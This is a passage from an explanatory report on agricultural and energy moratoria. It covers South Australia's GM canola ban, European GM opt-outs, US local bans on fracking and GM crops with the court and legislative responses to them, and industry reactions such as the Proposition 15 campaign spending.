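There was better evidence of a benefit on Kangaroo Island. Kangaroo Island Pure Grain sold canola to Japanese buyers who paid a high price and wanted grain with no GM content. Ordinary "non-GM" canola did not meet this requirement because Australian standards let it contain a little GM material. The company and its customers gave evidence to the review.

The island could offer this because water separates it from other canola fields and the company can trace every load to a particular farm. The company told Anderson that it could keep its Japanese customers even if the mainland grew GM crops, provided that the island did not. The island grew less than 2 percent of the state's canola, so exempting it would cost almost nothing. The moratorium therefore seems to have earned a premium for farmers on the island who had found a specific buyer, and extending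 it to the rest of the state added nothing to that premium.

### Can farmers keep GM and non-GM canola apart?

Australian grain handlers already sorted wheat and barley into many grades, and they added GM canola to the same system. In 2005 the responsible ministers agreed that non-GM canola could contain up to 0.9 percent approved GM material, the same limit the European Union uses.

Anderson drew mainly on Western Australia, where one cooperative handles 90 percent of the grain. The cooperative tests deliveries, then tests again for every 500 tonnes that reach a port. Over five harvests, 0.04 percent of loads exceeded the limit. Other researchers had found that less than 0.03 percent of the GM trait spread by pollen to plants 100 meters away. In the eastern states, 88 percent of surveyed growers said they had received no complaints about growing or moving GM canola.

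Anderson concluded that coexistence works. John Paull argued that it had already failed in *A Review of the Independent Review of the South Australian GM Food* (2019), a submission to the government's consultation on Anderson's findings. His main example is a dispute between two neighbors in Western Australia. GM canola from Michael Baxter's farm ended up on Steve Marsh's organic farm, and Marsh lost his organic certification. The two sides agreed that this had cost him $85,000. Marsh sued Baxter and lost, and the legal costs of the case were about $2 million.

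Anderson and Paull were describing different growers. A trace of GM seed does not matter to a farmer selling bulk canola under a 0.9 percent limit, but Marsh's certifier tolerated none. A ban protects organic farmers from this risk, and Anderson should have given it more attention than a passing mention of the case. But organic grain was worth less than 1 percent as much as Australia's conventional grain, and a state could protect those farmers more cheaply by making GM growers or seed companies compensate them. South Australia did not require such compensation when it lifted its ban. PIRSA's *Coexistence of GM and non-GM crop production systems* advises farmers to talk to their neighbors and tells organic growers to follow their certifier's standards.

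Paull also accuses Western Australia of hiding contamination by redefining "non-GM" to allow 0.9 percent GM material. The dates do not fit this accusation, because the ministers agreed on the limit three years before any state lifted its moratorium on GM canola.

### How much do Paull's other objections matter?

Paull's first complaint is that Anderson was not independent, because he had published papers favorable to GM crops since 2001. Appointing him was a poor choice if the government wanted to persuade opponents. His history is a good reason to check his numbers but does not show that they are wrong. Anderson published the assumptions behind his cost estimate, so anyone can repeat the arithmetic. His most important assumption, that only a tenth of the canola would be GM, lowered the estimated cost of the ban. Paull had also taken a side, since his earlier work compared GM crops to an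 invasive species.

Paull and Anderson also disagree about public opinion. Paull counts 168 of the 216 submissions to the review, or 78 percent, in favor of keeping the moratorium, while Anderson wrote that "the majority of submissions" favored removing it. Paull is right that Anderson's statement is false as written, because Anderson had set aside 150 nearly identical letters from a campaign website. Most of those letters came after the deadline, and many came from other states. Among the other 66 submissions, 59 percent favored removing the moratorium and 29 percent favored keeping it. A newspaper survey of 4,341 people was close to evenly split. These counts are a reason to doubt that South Australians clearly wanted the ban removed, but they don't affect the estimate of what it cost farmers.

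Paull found that GM canola sold for 7.2 percent less than non-GM canola at two Western Australian ports between 2014–15 and 2018–19, whereas Anderson had used a discount of about 5 percent. With Paull's figure, the GM advantage falls from $38 a hectare to about $20, and the low estimate of the ban's cost falls from $11 million to about $6 million. A discount of around 10 percent would eliminate the advantage. But a large discount does not make a ban useful, since farmers can choose not to plant GM canola.

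His health argument is that GM canola depends on glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, which he calls a carcinogen. Australian law left that health question to national regulators, so Anderson's instructions excluded it. Paull also objects to triazine weedkillers because Europe has banned them, although the European Union has withdrawn only some of the group. He seems to think that triazine-tolerant canola is a GM crop, but it is the conventional crop that South Australian farmers were already growing under the moratorium, so his objection is to the status quo.

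Finally, Paull warns that GM crops would endanger organic farming, since South Australia has 40 percent of the country's certified organic land. But most of that land is dry grazing country where nobody grows canola, so the figure makes the organic industry's exposure look much larger than it was.

### Why another estimate was so much larger

In 2018 Scott Biden, Stuart Smyth and David Hudson estimated that moratoria had cost Australian canola farmers $485.6 million between 2004 and 2014. Their figure is higher than Anderson's partly because it covers the whole country. South Australia accounted for about a tenth of Australia's canola exports, and a tenth of the national loss would be $49 million, or $4.4 million a year, compared with Anderson's $0.7 million to $2.2 million.

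Most of the remaining difference comes from assumptions about how many farmers would have switched. Biden and his coauthors assumed that Australians would have adopted GM canola as Canadians did, according to *Study Quantifies Cost of Delayed GM Canola Adoption in Australia* (2018), a summary by ISAAA, an organization that promotes GM crops. SAIFood (2016), a blog to which Smyth contributes, reports that 75 percent of Canadian canola farmers were growing GM canola by 2004, seven years after planting began.

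Australian farmers adopted GM canola much more slowly than Canadians did. Ten years after Victoria and New South Wales lifted their restrictions, GM varieties covered only about 10 percent of their canola. Western Australia, which has worse weeds, had reached 30 percent by 2015. Anderson explains that Australians already had good non-GM varieties that tolerated weedkillers, partly because the moratoria had led breeders to develop them. Canadians had fewer alternatives when they switched in the 1990s. Many Australian farmers also disliked the technology fee and did not want to rely too heavily on one weedkiller.

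So the Canadian comparison probably overstates the loss up to 2014 by a wide margin. ACIL Tasman, the consultants whose analysis Victoria used in its 2007 review, had earlier made the same mistake when they forecast that GM varieties would reach 80 percent within eight years.

South Australia's moratorium became more expensive as GM canola caught on elsewhere, and Anderson's 10 percent now looks too low for later years. OGTR reports that GM varieties made up about 46 percent of Australia's canola in 2024. If South Australia had kept its ban and its farmers would otherwise have planted GM canola at that rate, the ban would now be costing them around $4 million a year, at Anderson's $38 a hectare.

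### How the moratoria ended

Victoria and New South Wales both commissioned independent reviews in 2007 and allowed GM canola in 2008. New South Wales kept restrictions on other GM food crops until 2021. Western Australia held its own review, allowed limited planting in 2009 and opened the whole state to GM canola in 2010. It repealed its moratorium law in 2016. In these three states, the pause worked roughly as promised. Each government took a few years to study the market and then made a decision.

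South Australia took much longer to end its mainland ban. After Anderson reported, the Liberal government changed the regulations in October 2019 to allow GM crops there. The upper house of the state parliament struck the change down in December and blocked a bill with the same aim. In 2020 both main parties agreed on a compromise, and the new law took effect that November. It kept the ban on Kangaroo Island and gave each local council one chance to apply for a local ban.

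Eleven of the state's 68 councils applied. Most were in wine regions near Adelaide, according to InDaily's *SA’s first GM crops planted amid bumper harvest* (2021), and they argued that GM crops could damage their image and cost them millions of dollars in exports. They had to show an effect on markets, because the national government was still responsible for health and the environment. Unlike Kangaroo Island, which could cite a customer, the councils could only forecast this effect. The state's advisory committee unanimously found that none had enough evidence, and the minister rejected all 11.

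Tasmania's government has extended its moratorium to 2029, knowing that there was a cost. A Tasmanian impact statement had estimated that an earlier extension, to 2019, would cost a net $1.5 million, and that the state government would bear 70 percent of that as regulatory costs. Tasmania grows little canola, so its farmers give up less than South Australia's did. The Australian Capital Territory, which is mostly Canberra, also keeps a ban.

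### What has South Australia grown since?

South Australian farmers planted their first commercial GM canola in 2021. It isn't clear how much they have grown since, because the state's crop reports do not separate GM from non-GM canola, but the total canola area gives an upper limit. Farmers planted 220,800 hectares of canola in 2020–21, the last season under the ban, and 226,150 hectares in 2025–26, according to PIRSA's *South Australian Crop and Pasture Report 2025-26 Crop Performance Summary* (2026). PIRSA expected 237,000 hectares in 2026–27, according to its *South Australian Crop and Pasture Report 2026-27 Seeding Intentions* (2026).

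Lifting the ban has therefore not led to a canola boom. Anderson had not expected one, since he assumed GM canola would replace other canola. The area planted with lentils changed far more, growing from 186,700 to 485,600 hectares over the same five years without GM technology.

The state's January 2026 report also warns that "significant price penalties" for GM canola will probably influence which varieties farmers choose, but it gives no figure. If the discount is near 10 percent, Anderson's method would put the benefit of GM canola at roughly zero for an average grower, although the crop might still suit farmers with serious weed problems.

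Anderson's most optimistic projections have not come true either. He calculated that South Australian farmers could gain $25 million to $53 million by 2025 from a GM canola rich in omega-3 oil, if it sold for at least as much as ordinary canola. Regulators approved the crop in 2018, but at the end of 2025 nobody was growing it commercially in Australia. On the evidence so far, South Australian farmers got a useful option in 2020 but not a large increase in income.

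### Upper Austria and the European opt-out

European law required Upper Austria, a farming province on the German border, to support its objections to GM crops with new scientific evidence, even though its concerns were partly economic. An Australian state, by contrast, could object on economic grounds but not scientific ones.

In 2003 the province drafted a law banning GM crops and animals for three years. It argued that its many small and organic farms could not keep their crops separate from GM ones, and it had commissioned a study to support this. But the European Union already had common rules for approving GM crops. A country that wanted stricter rules had to present new scientific evidence about the environment or the workplace and show that the problem was specific to its territory and had arisen after the common rules were adopted.

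The European Food Safety Authority examined Upper Austria's study and found no new evidence in it. The European Commission rejected the law in September 2003, adding that small farms were common across the EU. Austria and the province challenged the decision and lost, first in 2005 and again on appeal in 2007.

Upper Austria's loss made little practical difference, because Austria had separately banned individual types of GM maize under a safeguard clause. Other European governments repeatedly voted down the Commission's attempts to have those bans lifted. Upper Austria remained without GM crops, but it relied on political support from other countries rather than a right of its own.

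A 2015 EU directive gave member governments the right to keep an approved GM crop out of all or part of their territory for reasons such as land use, farm policy, social and economic effects, or preventing GM material from mixing with other crops. Their reasons may not contradict the EU's assessment of the crop's environmental risks. A government can first ask the company that sells the seed to exclude that government's territory from the approval. If the company refuses, the government can pass a ban, but must justify it.

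By the October 2015 deadline for existing crops, 17 countries, including Austria, had opted out for all or part of their territory. Four regions had also opted out: Wallonia in Belgium, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which were then still in the EU. The companies did not object, so the governments never had to prove that their bans served any of the permitted purposes. Australian states had to name a market benefit, which Anderson could test, but European governments got their bans without making such a specific claim.

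The opt-outs probably cost most European farmers little in the short run. Farmers in the Union grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, and they grow it mainly in Spain. The long-run cost is harder to judge, because companies may have stopped seeking approval for crops that most of Europe would refuse. They were losing interest even before the directive. The German company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States in 2012, blaming a lack of acceptance in Europe.

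European governments may soon lose part of this power. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that plants altered by gene editing, which makes small, precise changes to DNA, fall under the same rules as other GM crops. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to treat many edited plants like conventional ones. National governments would not be able to ban farmers from growing those plants, but they could still opt out of other GM crops. The new rules would apply two years after they become law, so the 2015 opt-out still covered edited crops in 2026.

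## What happened when towns and counties acted on their own?

Unlike European Union member governments, which gained an explicit right to refuse GM crops in 2015, American towns and counties that banned GM crops or fracking usually had no such guarantee. Many found out only afterward whether their bans were legal. New York's highest court let two towns keep gas drillers out, but Colorado's highest court struck down a city's five-year pause on fracking, and Texas lawmakers cancelled a city's ban before any judge had ruled on it. These outcomes depended mostly on state law and hardly at all on what a town had learned about the risks.

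### Denton and House Bill 40

Denton, a university city of about 123,000 people in North Texas, sits on the Barnett Shale. Companies had drilled gas wells close to homes and on a high school campus. Residents first asked for tighter rules, and in 2013 the city increased the required distance between wells and homes to 1,200 feet. Residents were still dissatisfied, according to AAPG, the petroleum geologists' association. *After Fracking Ban, Denton Residents Ponder Next Steps* (Malewitz, 2015) reports that supporters of a ban said loopholes and earlier zoning decisions had made the new rules unenforceable.

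Campaigners in Denton, Texas, collected signatures for a ban on fracking. The city council voted it down 5–2 in July 2014, which sent the question to the voters. On November 4, nearly 59 percent of them approved the ban, making Denton the first city in Texas to outlaw fracking. The drafters had based the ban on the city's police power to protect health and safety, because years of disputes with the industry had convinced them that zoning would not work. The Texas Oil and Gas Association and the state's General Land Office sued within hours of the count.

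The legislature acted before the courts did. The Texas Tribune (2015) reported that House Bill 40 was the most prominent of many bills lawmakers filed in response to Denton's vote. It passed the House 125 to 20 and the Senate 24 to 7, margins large enough for it to take effect as soon as Governor Greg Abbott signed it on May 18, 2015.

The final text, from the Texas Legislature, gives the state exclusive jurisdiction over oil and gas operations. A city may keep a rule of its own only if the rule meets four conditions:

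- It regulates only activity at or above the surface, such as traffic, noise, lights, emergency response or "reasonable setback requirements".
- It is "commercially reasonable", meaning that a reasonably prudent company could still fully and economically exploit the gas.
- It does not effectively prohibit an operation by such a company.
- No other state or federal law preempts it.

Courts must presume that a city's rule is commercially reasonable if it has been in force for five years and drilling has continued in that time. The exception covers only municipalities, not counties.

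The House Research Organization's *Expressly preempting certain local oil and gas regulations* (2015) summarizes the arguments over the bill. Supporters said that state regulators had more expertise than city staff, that a company drilling one horizontal well under several cities could face contradictory rules, and that bans took property from people who owned the gas. Opponents replied that the state's rules were weak, with some fines unchanged for 30 years, and that cities had filled the gaps. They said the bill might void modest local rules, such as requirements to bury saltwater pipelines deep enough to protect city infrastructure or to survey for gas with vibrating trucks instead of explosives. They also worried about setbacks, which prohibit drilling within a certain distance of a building. A company could argue that setbacks fail the bill's third condition, even though the first condition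 allows them.

Fracking resumed in Denton on June 1, and police arrested six protesters in two days. The city could no longer enforce its ban, and the mayor said defending it had already cost about $220,000. Adam Briggle, who had helped lead the campaign for the ban, now favored repealing it because a defeat in court could set a precedent against every other city in Texas. The council agreed and called its decision a "strategic repeal", as CBS News' *Denton Leaders Repeal Voter-Approved Fracking Ban* reports.

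The ban lasted 196 days, according to *Five years later*, a retrospective in the local newspaper (Heinkel-Wolfe, 2019). By 2019, nobody had tested House Bill 40 in court, so Texas cities still did not know exactly which rules they could keep. The Railroad Commission of Texas, the state's oil and gas regulator, describes the division of authority broadly in a document titled *House Bill 40*. It says cities may adopt commercially reasonable rules for surface activity, while the state controls everything below ground.

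Less drilling was at stake than either side had thought. Opponents had predicted that Denton would lose jobs and tax revenue because of the ban, and Heinkel-Wolfe found that it lost them anyway. The state issued more than 1,000 drilling permits in the Barnett Shale in 2014 but only 42 in roughly the first ten months of 2019, because companies had moved to richer fields in West Texas. The city issued no new gas well permits in those five years, and the taxable value of its oil and gas property fell from $99 million to $73 million. One landowner had campaigned against the ban in return for a gas company's promise to rework his wells, and he was still waiting for the company to do it.

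### Fort Collins and Longmont

Voters in Fort Collins, Colorado, approved a five-year moratorium on fracking in November 2013 "to fully study the impacts" on property values and human health. Voters in Longmont, also in Colorado, had already adopted an outright ban. Trial judges struck down both measures in the summer of 2014, and the state's highest court upheld both rulings on the same day in May 2016.

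Longmont and Fort Collins both had home rule, which is unusually strong in Colorado. A home-rule city's ordinance overrides state law on purely local matters, but yields to it if the two conflict on a matter that also concerns the state. In *City of Longmont v. Colorado Oil and Gas Association* (2016) and its companion case, *City of Fort Collins v. Colo. Oil and Gas Ass'n* (2016), the Colorado Supreme Court held that fracking is a matter of both local and state concern, because cities control the use of their land and the state has an interest in uniform rules.

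The court still had to decide whether the moratorium conflicted with state law. The legislature had never expressly forbidden local limits on fracking. The court rejected the industry's argument that lawmakers had implicitly taken over the whole subject, because they had repeatedly acknowledged local authority over land use. The industry won on the narrower ground of operational conflict, which exists when a local measure would "materially impede or destroy a state interest". Colorado's oil and gas statute aimed to let each underground pool produce "up to its maximum efficient rate of production", subject to protections for health and the environment. Companies fracked virtually every well in the state, but under the moratorium, even a company that obeyed every state rule could not frack in Fort Collins until 2018.

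Judges normally apply this test by comparing the state and local laws, without looking at what happens in practice. Better evidence that fracking was dangerous therefore could not have saved Fort Collins's moratorium.

Fort Collins argued that a temporary "time-out" for study was different from a ban. It cited an earlier case about Central City, which had halted growth in its new casino district for ten months. The court said Central City had preserved the status quo, while Fort Collins was disrupting a practice common across Colorado. This distinction is debatable, because any local pause looks disruptive if the status quo is what companies do in the rest of the state. The court also considered a five-year moratorium "different in kind" from a brief pause, which is a more convincing reason to treat the two cases differently.

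The justices expressed no view on a moratorium "of materially shorter duration", but the case they found most similar involved a one-year pause. In that case, a federal court struck down a New Jersey town's pause on landlords converting apartments into condominiums, because the state meant to allow conversions and regulate them. The justices also mentioned that Colorado law lets counties pause certain construction for no more than six months. A Colorado city could reasonably have inferred that it could defend a pause of a few months but that a one-year pause would be risky.

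Repeated short pauses can also add up to a long one. Boulder County stopped taking applications for new oil and gas development in 2012, then extended or reimposed the moratorium eight times. The state sued after more than five years. *The State's Motion for Summary Judgment* (State of Colorado, 2017) argued that the 2016 rulings had clearly made the moratorium illegal.

Longmont had also written narrower drilling regulations, and the state and the industry had sued over those too. They dropped that suit in October 2014 and promised never to challenge the regulations, according to the City of Longmont's *Colorado Supreme Court Overturns Longmont's Fracking Restrictions*. The regulations stayed in force after the court overturned the ban.

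In 2019 Colorado's legislature passed Senate Bill 181, which made the state's oil and gas rules a minimum that localities may exceed, as Colorado Lawyer (2019) explains. Local governments can now limit where companies drill and impose some health and environmental rules, according to The Colorado Sun (2019). It is less clear whether they can ban fracking. Activists pointed out that nothing in the law forbids a ban, while the Colorado Oil and Gas Association said bans were still illegal. A residents' group asked a judge to reopen the Longmont case, but she refused in December 2019. She held that the "purported change" in the statute was not an extraordinary enough reason to revive a closed case, as OK Energy Today's *Colorado judge closes fracking ban case in Longmont* (2019) reports. To seek a ban again, Longmont's voters would have needed a new measure.

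### Why New York's towns won

Dryden, a rural town near Ithaca, amended its zoning in August 2011 to ban all oil and gas exploration, extraction and storage. Middlefield, which includes part of Cooperstown, did the same that year after commissioning a study of how fracking would affect the town. Norse Energy, which had been buying leases in Dryden since 2006, sued Dryden, and a company that had leased out land for drilling sued Middlefield.

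The companies' case looked stronger than the one in Colorado, because New York's oil and gas statute explicitly overrides all local laws "relating to the regulation of the oil, gas and solution mining industries". They argued that a ban on drilling was plainly such a law, and that the state could not have a coherent energy policy if each of its 932 towns made its own.

The towns won in June 2014, when the New York Court of Appeals decided *Matter of Wallach v Town of Dryden*. The court relied on a 1987 case about a gravel mine, in which it had held that the state had taken over regulation of how companies mine but left local zoning to decide where. The judges would strike down a zoning law only if they found a "clear expression" that the legislature wanted to override local control over land use.

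The judges examined the oil and gas statute's wording, structure and history for evidence that legislators meant to override local zoning. In laws on hazardous waste sites and casinos, legislators had mentioned zoning by name when they meant to override it, but the oil and gas statute did not mention it. Most of the statute dealt with technical matters such as well casing and spacing. In 1978 lawmakers had also changed its stated purpose from promoting oil and gas development to regulating it.

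The companies' best argument concerned an exception in the same clause, which lets towns keep control of their roads and property taxes. They argued that the legislature would not have needed to exempt roads and taxes if the clause covered only drilling operations. The court answered that a limit on truck trips and a tax based on how much gas a company produces both affect its operations. In dissent, Judge Eugene Pigott accepted that towns could zone drilling out of particular districts, but he thought that a blanket ban regulated the industry "under the pretext of zoning". The court had already rejected a similar argument in 1996, when it held that a town with minerals under it need not allow mining anywhere.

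Differences between the statutes explain only part of why Dryden won and Fort Collins lost. One goal of New York's law was "a greater ultimate recovery of oil and gas", which is close to Colorado's goal of maximum efficient production. New York's judges took this as an instruction to drill efficiently wherever drilling was allowed, while Colorado's judges took their state's version as a reason to allow drilling throughout the state.

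The courts also applied different legal tests. In New York, a company had to show that the legislature had clearly taken away the town's power. In Colorado, it only had to show that the city was interfering with the legislature's goals, which is much easier to do against a ban. The practical stakes may also have mattered. Colorado had a large industry that depended on fracking, whereas New York's statewide moratorium was still in force, so the ruling there didn't block any drilling that could otherwise have begun.

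The wording of a local measure could also affect whether it survived in court. Dryden and Middlefield excluded all oil and gas drilling, which made their laws clearly about land use. Fort Collins stopped only fracking and the storage of its waste. Under New York's distinction, a law against one technique looks more like a rule about how companies drill, so a town there might have been safer with the broader ban. Dryden had also declared state and federal drilling permits invalid within its borders, but the trial judge struck that part out.

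New York's judges said that the legislature could take away towns' power to ban fracking at any time. It never did. Six months after the ruling, the state decided to prohibit high-volume fracking everywhere and cited the spread of town bans as one of its reasons.

### County bans on GM crops

Mendocino County, a wine-growing area north of San Francisco, passed the first county ban on GM crops in March 2004, and several other California counties followed. Farm groups and seed companies then asked state legislatures to bar local governments from regulating seeds. More than a dozen states passed such laws between 2004 and 2006, and more than two dozen had them by 2017. Most of these states had no county bans to cancel, and their legislatures were reacting to the bans in California.

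California's own limits on local rules came later and were milder. Since 2015, counties have needed the state agriculture secretary's consent to adopt new rules on crops or seeds, but the legislature let existing ordinances stand, so Mendocino kept its ban.

Two neighboring counties in southern Oregon voted to ban GM crops in May 2014, but only Jackson County's ban survived, because it had qualified for the ballot earlier. When the legislature reserved seed regulation to the state in a special session in the fall of 2013, it made an exception for Jackson County, whose measure had already qualified. Josephine County's measure had not yet qualified, and a state judge ruled its ban invalid in 2016.

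### Maui's study condition

Maui County's 2014 initiative was more ambitious than the others because it tied a moratorium on GM crops to a detailed plan for studying them. Hawaii's climate lets seed companies grow crops year-round, which speeds up the breeding of new varieties. Monsanto farmed about 3,000 acres of corn and soybeans in the county and employed about 500 residents, according to Civil Beat's *Maui Initiative to Ban GMO Crops Gets Enough Signatures for Ballot* (2014). Dow's subsidiary Mycogen Seeds worked on the island of Molokai, also in the county. Some of the plants were experimental, and residents worried as much about the pesticides sprayed on the fields as about the altered genes.

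The Maui County initiative, reproduced in Maui Sierra Club's *GMO Initiative*, made it illegal to grow or test GM organisms anywhere in the county. It exempted crops already in mid-growth and academic research in enclosed laboratories, but not GM papaya trees in residents' backyards. Violators faced up to a year in jail and civil penalties of $10,000 for a first offense and up to $50,000 for later ones, with each day counted separately.

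A company that wanted to resume growing had to give the county enough money to study its operations. Within 90 days of payment, the county council would choose a group of scientists and health experts with no ties to the industry. They would decide on the scope of the study after 30 days of public comment. An independent consultant would then have 18 months to carry it out, with four public hearings, and the county would publish all the raw data. The study had to examine:

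- how far GM plants might spread their genes to other plants, or even to other species, and whether anyone could recall them once released;
- whether pesticides from the fields were reaching groundwater, the ocean and reefs, or harming people through the air and dust;
- whether anyone had tested the safety of the pesticide combinations that companies were using;
- whether birth defects were more common near large GM operations on Maui and Kauai.

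These were sensible questions, and local measurements could have answered several of them because Maui, unlike New York, had operations to examine. But the moratorium would have stopped cultivation before the study began, leaving researchers much less dust and spray to measure. They could still have tested groundwater and reviewed health records.

Even a reassuring study would not have ended the halt. The council would also have had to hold a public hearing, approve the change by a two-thirds vote, and find that releasing the company would cause no significant harm and would bring "significant benefits" to the health of present and future residents. A company growing seed corn for mainland farmers could perhaps have shown that it was harmless, but it is hard to see how it could have shown that it was making people on Maui healthier.

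The two sides argued over what to call the measure. The county clerk left the word "moratorium" off the ballot title, and supporters complained to Civil Beat (2014) that it had been a moratorium throughout the previous year. The judges who later reviewed it thought "ban" was more accurate, because the measure would last until the council chose to change it.

The initiative trailed by 19 points in the early counts on November 4, 2014, but passed by more than 1,000 votes, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Maui Ballot Initiative to Ban GMOS Passes* (2014). Its supporters sued in state court on November 12 to have it declared legal. Monsanto, Dow's subsidiary, farm groups and local businesses sued in federal court the next day to have it struck down.

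The county was nominally the defendant, but its mayor and council had publicly opposed the initiative. On November 17, with the county's agreement, a federal magistrate judge barred it from certifying or enforcing the new law until the court had ruled. The initiative's supporters had to join the case to defend it. A federal trial judge declared the initiative invalid in June 2015, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in *Atay v. County of Maui* (2016).

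The appeals judges needed both federal and state law to void the whole measure. Under the federal Plant Protection Act, states and counties generally may not add their own controls on plants that the U.S. Department of Agriculture regulates as pests. Nearly all GM plants are initially regulated this way because developers make them with a soil bacterium that can harm plants. The Act therefore protected the companies' field trials of experimental crops.

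Once the department has decided that a GM crop is not a pest, though, it can no longer regulate the crop. The companies argued that counties should not be able to ban what the federal government had cleared. The judges disagreed, because most American corn, soybeans and cotton are GM varieties, and the companies' reading would have stopped states and counties from regulating "an enormous swath of agriculture". Federal law therefore did not prevent Maui from banning commercial GM crops.

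The judges held that state law overrode that part of the initiative. Hawaii has several statutes on noxious weeds, seeds, plant quarantine and invasive species, none of which mentions GM crops. The state's agriculture department had the power to issue rules to stop GM plants from contaminating others, but had not done so. The judges still inferred from the breadth of the statutes that the legislature wanted the department to be the only regulator of harmful plants. They also quoted the initiative's description of GM organisms as "a possible invasive species" as evidence that the county was regulating a subject that belonged to the state.

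Hawaii's legislature had not addressed GM crops, and New York's judges would probably have taken that to mean Maui County could decide for itself. In Hawaii, Maui instead lost its power to regulate the crops, which left the decision to an agency that had not used its own power to regulate them.

The study never took place because companies had to pay for it only if they wanted to be released from the halt, and after the November injunction there was no halt to be released from. Suing had always been more attractive to them, because if they won they could carry on at once, while paying for the study meant waiting about two years for a vote they might well lose. The county could have paid for a study itself, but its leaders had opposed the initiative from the start. If voters had ordered the county to fund the study in a separate measure, that order might have survived when the ban did not.

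### Do local bans invite preemption?

Many planners have concluded from the fracking disputes that towns should avoid bans. *Something Wired This Way Comes* (Zwick, 2024) supports this view with field work among municipal planners in five Marcellus Shale states. It argues that outright bans lead states to step in and that targeted regulation has lasted.

Longmont offers the clearest support, since the same opponents challenged both its ban and its narrower regulations, and only the regulations survived. That was due to a settlement, though, so no court ever approved them. Texas and Oklahoma also fit, because lawmakers in both states blocked bans but deliberately left room for milder rules. Oklahoma's 2015 law prevents cities and counties from banning oil and gas operations but lets them regulate traffic, noise, odors and fencing, according to Oil & Gas Journal.

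Other cases fit less well. The bans in Dryden, Middlefield, Mendocino and Jackson County survived. In 2013 the Hawaiian county of Kauai chose targeted regulation, requiring large growers to disclose the pesticides they used and keep buffer zones around places such as schools. The Ninth Circuit struck that down on the same day as Maui's ban, according to *Ninth Circuit Says Hawaii Counties Can't Regulate GM Crops*, from Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation. In most of the states that passed seed laws, counties lost their power without having banned anything.

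Targeted rules also last partly because industry has less reason to fight them. A rule may therefore survive because it is well designed or because it has little effect. Denton's larger setback was still law when residents asked for a ban because it was not protecting them.

The size of the local industry seems to predict preemption at least as well as the form of the measure. Texas had thousands of gas wells and many owners of mineral rights, and its legislature overrode Denton's ban within seven months. New York had no shale wells, and Mendocino had little or no GM farming. Bans are safest where there is little activity to stop, so the bans that survive look more successful than they are. Where the industry is already large, the state is much more likely to preempt a local ban, and other places may lose authority as a result. Fort Worth and Arlington sent officials to testify against House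 Bill 40, but they lost their authority over anything below ground because of Denton's vote.

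## How did the affected industries respond outside court?

While lawsuits and preemption bills took months or years, many companies moved their business elsewhere or tried to persuade voters and officials. A few looked for ways around the rules, and Monsanto gave up on a crop that no state had banned.

### Moving to Pennsylvania

Most gas companies responded to New York's moratorium by drilling in other states. In December 2014, Bloomberg quoted industry lawyers and lobbyists as saying that many New York leases had expired and that companies had left for Ohio and Pennsylvania. Thomas West, an Albany lawyer who represented several gas companies, said he knew of no company that was "shovel-ready" and waiting for the state's decision. Gas prices had fallen 62 percent since the moratorium began, so a company with good sites in Pennsylvania had little reason to fight for untested land in New York.

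Norse Energy, a Norwegian company, could not move so easily. It had leased about 180,000 acres in New York, 130,000 of them above the Marcellus Shale or the deeper Utica Shale, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Highest Bid for Norse Energy $2.65M* (2014). Its American subsidiary sought bankruptcy protection in December 2012, according to The Evening Sun's *Norse Energy Files For Chapter 11* (2012). The following August it failed to sell its leases and pipeline rights. In October 2013 it closed and dismissed its last eight employees, according to *Company Declares Bankruptcy Due To NY Fracking Moratorium*. The highest bid for the company in April 2014 was $2.65 million, or about $20 an acre if it covered all 130,000 acres. Before the moratorium, companies had paid landowners near the border signing bonuses averaging about $2,700 an acre.

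Norse blamed the moratorium for its bankruptcy, but that was probably only part of the explanation. New York still allowed vertical wells, and Norse had hundreds of them. Dennis Holbrook, its former chief legal officer, said in Innovation Trail's *Whose fault was Norse Energy's bankruptcy* that drilling vertical wells was like racing a Model T against newer cars. But Bradford Drilling Associates, which had agreed to invest $9 million in 30 vertical wells, accused Norse of going almost 100 percent over budget and stopping after six. Holbrook said these allegations were unproven. If they were true, Norse was struggling even with the kind of drilling New York permitted.

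Holbrook also said Norse would have left New York six years earlier if it had known how long the state would take. This is a fair complaint about a pause with no end date. Norse kept its leases because a decision always seemed to be coming.

The delay also kept some landowners in leases they wanted to end. Norse's leases ran for five years, but the company extended them, arguing that the moratorium had prevented it from drilling. Eighty-nine landowners sued to end their leases, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *New York Landowners Challenge Norse Energy USA over Leases*. Chesapeake Energy gave up about 200 leases after losing a similar case. Anschutz Exploration, which had started the lawsuit against Dryden that Norse later took over, let its New York leases lapse. Landowners who got their gas rights back could sign with another company, but Norse's failed sale suggests that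 few companies were interested.

### Campaign money in California and Maui

In 1976, Californians voted on Proposition 15, which could have closed the state's reactors. A 1974 law had capped each side's campaign spending at about $1.2 million, but the committee opposing the measure, Citizens for Jobs and Energy, won its challenge to the cap two months before the vote. In *Citizens for Jobs & Energy v. Fair Political Practices Com* (1976), the Supreme Court of California ruled for the committee because the U.S. Supreme Court had just found that similar limits for federal candidates violated free speech. The committee's main backers were utilities such as Pacific Gas & Electric and nuclear contractors such as Westinghouse and Bechtel, according to Ann Arbor District Library's *Nuclear Power*, a newspaper article from that spring.

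Thomas (1988), in *Corporate campaign spending and initiative outcomes in California*, put final spending at $8.1 million against the measure and $2.5 million for it, in 1986 dollars. Before adjusting for inflation, opponents spent roughly $4 million, more than three times the old cap. Voters rejected the measure by two to one.

The money probably made the defeat larger but did not cause it. Thomas compared 32 California initiatives and found that each extra percentage point in a side's share of campaign spending was associated with another 0.23 points of the vote. Supporters of Proposition 15 accounted for 24 percent of the spending. By Thomas's estimate, equal spending would have gained them about 6 points, and they needed more than 17. The estimate is an average across very different measures, but the gap is wide. *California's Proposition 15*, an analysis by the utility Pacific Gas and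 Electric, concluded that voters had found the measure too drastic. Opponents had warned voters about higher electricity costs and lost jobs.

The federal government also gave the opponents some help. Before the vote, the federal energy research agency increased its exhibits and publications in California, and senior officials wanted these to present nuclear power favorably. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *Federal Attempts to Influence the Outcome of the June 1976 California Nuclear* (1978) that this was legal.

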